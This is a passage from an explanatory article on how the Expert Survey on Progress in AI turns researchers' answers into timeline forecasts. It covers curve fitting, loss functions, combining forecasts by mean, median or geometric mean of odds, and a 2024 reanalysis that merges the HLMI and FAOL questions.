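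Their absence matters more to someone who wants the views of people who work with unreleased models, because the ESPAI provides little information about those views. A survey team would have to find such researchers through their employers or personal contacts, and the sample might then depend on who knows whom.

Mitchell also noticed that AI Impacts' invitation list left out FAccT and AIES, which she called the top venues for AI and ethics. Researchers who publish there may be more concerned about present harms than about extinction, but AI Impacts can't tell whether their forecasts differ too without inviting them.

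## Combining thousands of answers into one forecast

Even if every researcher had answered the 2023 ESPAI, the ESPAI team would still have had to combine thousands of forecasts into one. In his 2024 reanalysis, Adamczewski tried alternatives to the team's gamma curves and to averaging them. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced the results and public code for reproducing them. The type of curve made very little difference, but the method of combining the curves had a considerable effect, mainly on the early and late parts of the forecast.

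### From three answers to a curve

For each milestone, a respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Before fitting curves, Grace and colleagues removed the answers they couldn't use. In 555 answers, the probability fell over time, which is impossible. In another 117, the three probabilities added up to 100% and the respondent had given falling probabilities elsewhere. These respondents may have thought they were dividing 100% among three periods. A further 568 answers were incomplete, and 116 lacked a usable number. If these categories don't overlap, the team discarded about 8% of the 17,793 answers.

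When the form asked for a number of years, some respondents typed a calendar year or a word instead. The team also converted these answers, for example changing "2033" to 10, and recorded "never" and "infinity" as 100 million years.

For a single question under a single framing, one could just report the raw answers, and Adamczewski thinks that may be the better choice. Combining the two framings requires whole curves, because the two halves of the sample gave different points on them. The longest fixed-years horizon also differs between HLMI and FAOL. Grace and colleagues say this difference began as a mistake in an earlier round and that they kept it for consistency.

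To match all three answers exactly, the shape k and scale θ of a gamma curve would have to satisfy three equations:

F(t₁; k, θ) = p₁
F(t₂; k, θ) = p₂
F(t₃; k, θ) = p₃

Any two of the equations normally determine k and θ, so the third holds only by coincidence. Changing θ stretches or compresses the curve along the time axis without changing the ratios between its dates, so those ratios depend only on k.

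A hypothetical respondent might give a milestone a 10% chance within 5 years and a 50% chance within 20. The second date is four times the first, which requires a k of about 1.5, and θ must then be about 17 years. This curve reaches 90% after about 53 years. If the respondent gives 150 years for 90%, no gamma curve can match all three answers.

### Choosing which answer to miss

The analyst therefore needs a loss function, a formula that measures how badly a curve misses the answers, and picks the curve with the lowest loss. If pᵢ is a probability from the respondent's answers and qᵢ is the fitted curve's probability for the same year, the ESPAI papers minimize the squared error,

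L = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)².

Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead:

L = −Σ [pᵢ ln qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − qᵢ)].

The table compares two gamma curves for the invented respondent. One has k = 1.5 and passes almost exactly through the two earlier answers. The other has k = 1, which means the chance is the same each year.

| | Respondent's answer | Curve with k = 1.5 | Curve with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 10% | 10.2% | 15.9% |
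| Within 20 years | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Within 150 years | 90% | 99.95% | 99.4% |
| Squared error | | 0.0099 | 0.0124 |
| Log loss | | 1.78 | 1.56 |

Squared error favors k = 1.5. Both curves are nearly ten points too high at 150 years, so the choice depends on which curve better fits the five-year answer. Log loss favors k = 1 because it heavily penalizes a curve that leaves too little probability that the milestone hasn't been reached. The respondent gives that a 1 in 10 chance after 150 years, compared with about 1 in 180 on the k = 1 curve and about 1 in 2,000 on the k = 1.5 curve.

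In one real case from the 2023 data, a respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the gamma curve fitted by squared error gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski calculates that the odds differ by a factor of 777, as large a change as going from 50% to more than 99.8%. In roughly the worst 15% of fits, the curve matches two answers well and misses the third badly. In the examples he shows, the missed answer is always the one at 10% or 90%.

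He also replaced the gamma with what he calls flexible distributions, which pass through all three points and are smooth between them. The method is proprietary and his code relies on a paid service, but he published the fitted curves so others can check the results. A curve that matches people's answers seems clearly preferable to one that departs from them, especially since the ESPAI papers never justified using the gamma.

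None of this makes much difference to the combined forecast, which hardly changes with a different loss function, flexible distributions, or other standard families such as the Weibull. Adamczewski suggests that this is because most of the gamma fits were acceptable, but says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small. Arithmetic explains part of it. Raising a probability from 90% to 99.98% changes the odds enormously but adds only about ten percentage points. If 15% of the curves were ten points too high in the same year, the average would rise by 1.5 points.

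### Three ways to combine the curves

An analyst can combine the fitted curves vertically, by picking a year and combining the probabilities the curves give for it, or horizontally, by picking a probability and combining the years in which the curves reach it.

The ESPAI papers work vertically and take the ordinary mean of the probabilities:

P(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n.

The median takes the middle probability instead. Another option, which some specialists recommend, is the geometric mean of odds. The analyst turns each probability into odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root and turns the result back into a probability:

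o = [p₁/(1 − p₁) × p₂/(1 − p₂) × … × pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]^(1/n)
P = o / (1 + o).

Adamczewski compares the mean of probabilities and the geometric mean of odds on two pairs of forecasts.

| Forecasts | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

In the top row, the odds are 1/99 and 1/9. Their product is 1/891, and its square root is about 1/30, which is a probability of 3.2%. When the lower forecast drops from 1% to 0.1%, the mean of probabilities barely changes, while the geometric mean of odds falls by two-thirds.

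That sensitivity helps only if someone who wrote 0.1% meant 0.1% and not 1%. The one-in-X surveys suggest that many people, at least among the public, don't have such precise small probabilities in mind. Very high answers raise the same problem. A commenter under the Effective Altruism Forum post *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* assumes that respondents who give automation a 100% chance are overconfident, and doubts that they really mean something like 90%. If they are overconfident, a rule that gives their answers extra influence is a poor choice.

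With more than two forecasts, the median also differs from the mean. Suppose three forecasters each expect a steady chance per year and give the milestone a 50% chance of arriving within 5, 20 and 150 years, respectively.

| Years from now | The three forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50%, 16%, 2% | 23% | 16% | 14% |
| 20 | 94%, 50%, 9% | 51% | 50% | 53% |
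| 60 | 99.98%, 87.5%, 24% | 71% | 87.5% | 95% |

The median starts below the mean and ends up above it. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations he plotted. Early on, a few people who expect rapid progress raise the mean, and later a few who expect a very long wait lower it. Neither group affects the median much. At 60 years, the geometric mean of odds is the highest of the three because one forecaster is almost certain, with odds of about 4,000 to 1.

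### Zeros, ones and a hundred million years

Applying the geometric mean of odds to the ESPAI requires altering the data, because some respondents gave probabilities of 0 or 1. A probability of 0 has odds of 0, so a single such answer makes the mean 0. A probability of 1 has infinite odds, so the mean is undefined if one respondent gives 0 and another gives 1. Such answers are common. Among respondents asked for the chance of FAOL within ten years, the median answer was 0%.

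Fitted curves also introduce a rounding error that biases the result upward. A computer can store a probability as small as 10⁻¹⁸, but it rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1, so very high probabilities become certainties while equally extreme low ones do not.

One remedy is to winsorize the forecasts, which means replacing any value beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself. But the choice of limit can determine the answer. For forecasts of 0.1% and 10%, the geometric mean of odds is 1.0% without a limit, 3.2% with a lower limit of 1%, and 10% with a lower limit of 10%. Adamczewski considers this too subjective for a headline result. He found that for HLMI and FAOL, the geometric mean of odds with limits of about 10% and 90% is roughly the same as the ordinary mean of probabilities. But he thinks such limits are extreme, since the survey asks people when the probability will reach 10% and 90%.

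Averaging years works even worse, because a wait can't be shorter than zero but has no upper limit. One answer of "never", recorded as 100 million years, adds 100,000 years to the mean of a thousand answers. For a 50% chance of FAOL, the median answer in the fixed-probabilities half was 70 years and the mean was 784,000. About 390 people answered in that form, so three answers of "never" would account for nearly all of that mean. The mean would also depend on the coding rule, since in the 2022 round the team had replaced "never" with the highest number any other respondent gave.

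This barely affects the mean of probabilities. A doubter's curve adds almost nothing to the forecast for this century, whether it starts to rise in 10,000 years or in 100 million.

The median gives the same answer whether it is taken over probabilities or over years, which is the only reason Adamczewski offers for choosing it. He believes this is a theorem but has not proved it. It holds for an odd number of respondents with steadily rising curves, because the median probability in 2050 is at least 30% exactly when more than half of the curves have reached 30% by then. That is also exactly when the median year for reaching 30% is 2050 or earlier. With an even number, the two medians can differ slightly because each is the average of two middle values, but with hundreds of respondents the difference should hardly matter.

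### Three forecasts from one survey

The table gives the dates from Adamczewski's comparison. The last column is the number of years between the 20% and 80% dates.

| Forecast | Curves | Combined by | 20% | 50% | 80% | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Gamma | Mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | 79 |
| FAOL | Gamma | Mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 | 792 |
| HLMI and FAOL together | Flexible | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | 55 |

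The 80% date for FAOL is eight centuries away because a minority of doubters pulls down the mean, not because the typical respondent expects to wait that long. If 15% of the curves are still near zero, the rest have to average 94% before the mean reaches 80%. By 2500, most respondents' curves are close to 100%, but the doubters keep the mean well below the median.

The HLMI forecast also has a longer tail than its 10% and 50% dates suggest. With a steady chance per year and a 50% date of 2047, it would reach 80% in 2079, but it actually reaches 80% in 2110 and is a little over that in 2116. Respondents would therefore have to see about a 38% chance of a disruption of science, not the 46% estimated earlier, for that to explain the whole gap between HLMI and FAOL.

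The combined median has the narrowest range of the three, although it pools answers to two questions that people answered very differently. It reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than even the HLMI forecast, which is at 80% in 2110. Pooling can't explain this, because the FAOL forecast is only at 50% in 2110, so an equal mix of the two would be at 65% that year. The narrow range comes from using the median, so it isn't evidence that researchers are more certain or agree more than the earlier analysis suggested. Adamczewski himself has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement.

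The Effective Altruism Forum post drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures, as its title shows. The combined median does put the 20% date 17 years later than the HLMI forecast and the 50% date 26 years later, but it puts the 80% date seven years earlier.

### 2110 or 2116

The table's 50% date for FAOL is meant to reproduce the earlier method, but it is 2110, and Grace and colleagues give 2116. A revision for the journal can't explain the difference, because 2116 already appears as the published figure in the reanalysis, which AI Impacts (2024) posted in December 2024, ten months before the journal version appeared.

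Adamczewski doesn't explain the mismatch, but small differences in data handling are the most likely cause. He wrote his code from scratch because the earlier analysis relied on notebooks that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order. The two calculations agree on 2047 for HLMI, where the curve is steep, but the FAOL curve is much flatter. It takes 59 years to climb from 20% to 50%, about half a percentage point per year, and then slows further. A six-year gap on this curve therefore corresponds to at most about three percentage points, and probably less. The published date for FAOL is 2116, and 2110 is useful only for comparisons within his table.

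### Should HLMI and FAOL be one forecast?

Adamczewski merged the two questions by pooling all the answers before taking the median. More people had answered about HLMI, so he resampled the FAOL answers until both questions had equal weight.

His main reason is the selective reporting described earlier. He expects people to remember only one number whatever the survey team does. For evidence, he looked at the 20 articles on the first two pages of Google Scholar results citing the 2023 survey's preprint. Seven gave a date for at least one of the two milestones. Of these, six reported only HLMI and one reported both HLMI and FAOL. Seven articles are a small sample, but the skew toward HLMI is clear.

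He also points out that the ESPAI team already merges forecasts that depend on wording. The published date of 2047 combines forecasts from the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities halves, which are 17 years apart. Someone who objects on principle to merging different framings should object to that figure too.

However, the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities forms are about the same event, while HLMI and FAOL have different definitions and instructions. The 2073 date is a reasonable compromise between two flawed measurements if the gap between HLMI and FAOL is purely an effect of wording, but it is a date for neither event if respondents were thinking of different ones. Nobody knows which is the case, so weighting HLMI and FAOL equally is also a judgment.

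Publishing only a merged date would hide the survey's most puzzling result and make it impossible to tell whether a later change came from HLMI, FAOL or both. Adamczewski agrees that the separate results should remain available, and rates his confidence in merging as only "moderate". A headline with both dates, such as 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, takes little more space than one date and makes selective quotation easier to spot.

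### How much researchers disagree

The ESPAI papers plot the average forecast with a 95% confidence interval, which shows the uncertainty about the average that comes from surveying a limited number of people. If individual probabilities for some year have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, 1,714 answers determine their average to within about 1.7 points. A casual reader could easily mistake such a narrow band for near agreement among researchers. Grace and colleagues warn that the band is thinner in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was larger, not because opinions had converged. They also plot a random selection of individual curves to illustrate the spread.

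Adamczewski replaces the confidence interval with a shaded band that contains the middle half of the individual curves. In his combined forecast, the band runs from 1% to 60% in 2048 and from 25% to 100% in 2103. He also tried wider bands, but one containing 95% of the curves would have covered almost the entire plot. Replacing the confidence interval is the change he is most confident about, and probably the most useful one in the reanalysis.

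Part of the shaded area comes from wording, because it mixes two questions and two framings. He acknowledges that purists might therefore call expert opinion unstable or undefined instead of divided. But the raw answers differ widely even among people who saw the same question. Asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, 15% of respondents gave 4% or less and another 15% gave 75% or more. For the full automation of retail sales within 20 years, the middle half of the answers ranged from 30% to 90%.

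Opinion on FAOL is polarized. In 2080 and 2100, one large group of curves is near 0% and another is near 100%, so a mean of around 50% is close to hardly anyone's forecast. The median can change sharply when only a few people change their answers. If 51 people out of 100 give 5% and 49 give 95%, the median is 5%. If two people switch from 5% to 95%, the median jumps to 95%, while the mean moves only from 49% to 51%. Readers need to see the two groups to understand either the mean or the median.

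The choice between mean and median also affects questions that ask for a single probability. According to Portfolio, the mean answer to the general extinction question in the 2024 round was 18.3%, while the median was 10%. The choice can also affect whether a trend appears. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of extremely bad outcomes from HLMI fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, so the change was mostly in answers above the median.

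For timing, Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the curve instead of one, for example a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The two points show that the forecast is uncertain, but not that a quarter of the individual curves give less than 1% for 2048 and another quarter give more than 60%.

### The 2024 round

AI Impacts planned to use the new code for later rounds, but that code can run either the old or the new method. Portfolio's methodological note on the 2024 round covers the invitations, replies and exclusions but not the aggregation rule. The published dates show only that the team again treated HLMI and FAOL separately.

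If the team did change the rule, part of the move from 2047 to 2042 could come from that change, though probably only a small part. Adamczewski found that his settings and the earlier ones give very similar 50% dates when applied to each question separately. The 20% and 80% dates would be much harder to compare between rounds. Analyzing both rounds with the same code and settings would remove the doubt.

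### Which rule forecasts best

There is little direct evidence on which rule gives the most accurate forecasts of AI milestones. The survey on AI progress in 2025 used the median of the forecasters' median predictions, and its benchmark forecasts were mostly accurate. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that this aggregate was too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Neither that post nor Epoch AI's review compares the median with any other rule, so the good results on benchmarks could be due to the forecasters, the questions or the short horizon rather than the rule.

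Mathematics gives the mean of probabilities one advantage. Under the Brier score, the mean never does worse than the forecasters' average score. If x is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, and p̄ is the mean forecast, then

(p̄ − x)² ≤ [(p₁ − x)² + … + (pₙ − x)²] / n.

The median has no such guarantee. Take the polarized group again, with 51 people at 5% and 49 at 95%. Lower scores are better.

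| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast (49%) | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Median forecast (5%) | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Average of individual scores | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The median is extremely accurate if the slightly larger group is right and extremely inaccurate if it is wrong. Opinion on FAOL is divided, so the mean is the safer choice there. Over many questions, though, a more confident rule will often be more accurate for a group that is usually right.

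Researchers could also score each rule on the ESPAI's ten-year forecasts from 2016, but the outcomes are linked, which is also a problem when comparing the two framings. The mean usually gives higher probabilities than the median for early dates, so a decade of unexpectedly fast progress would favor the mean on most tasks at once. A convincing test would need several rounds of forecasts, covering periods when AI progressed faster than expected and periods when it progressed more slowly.
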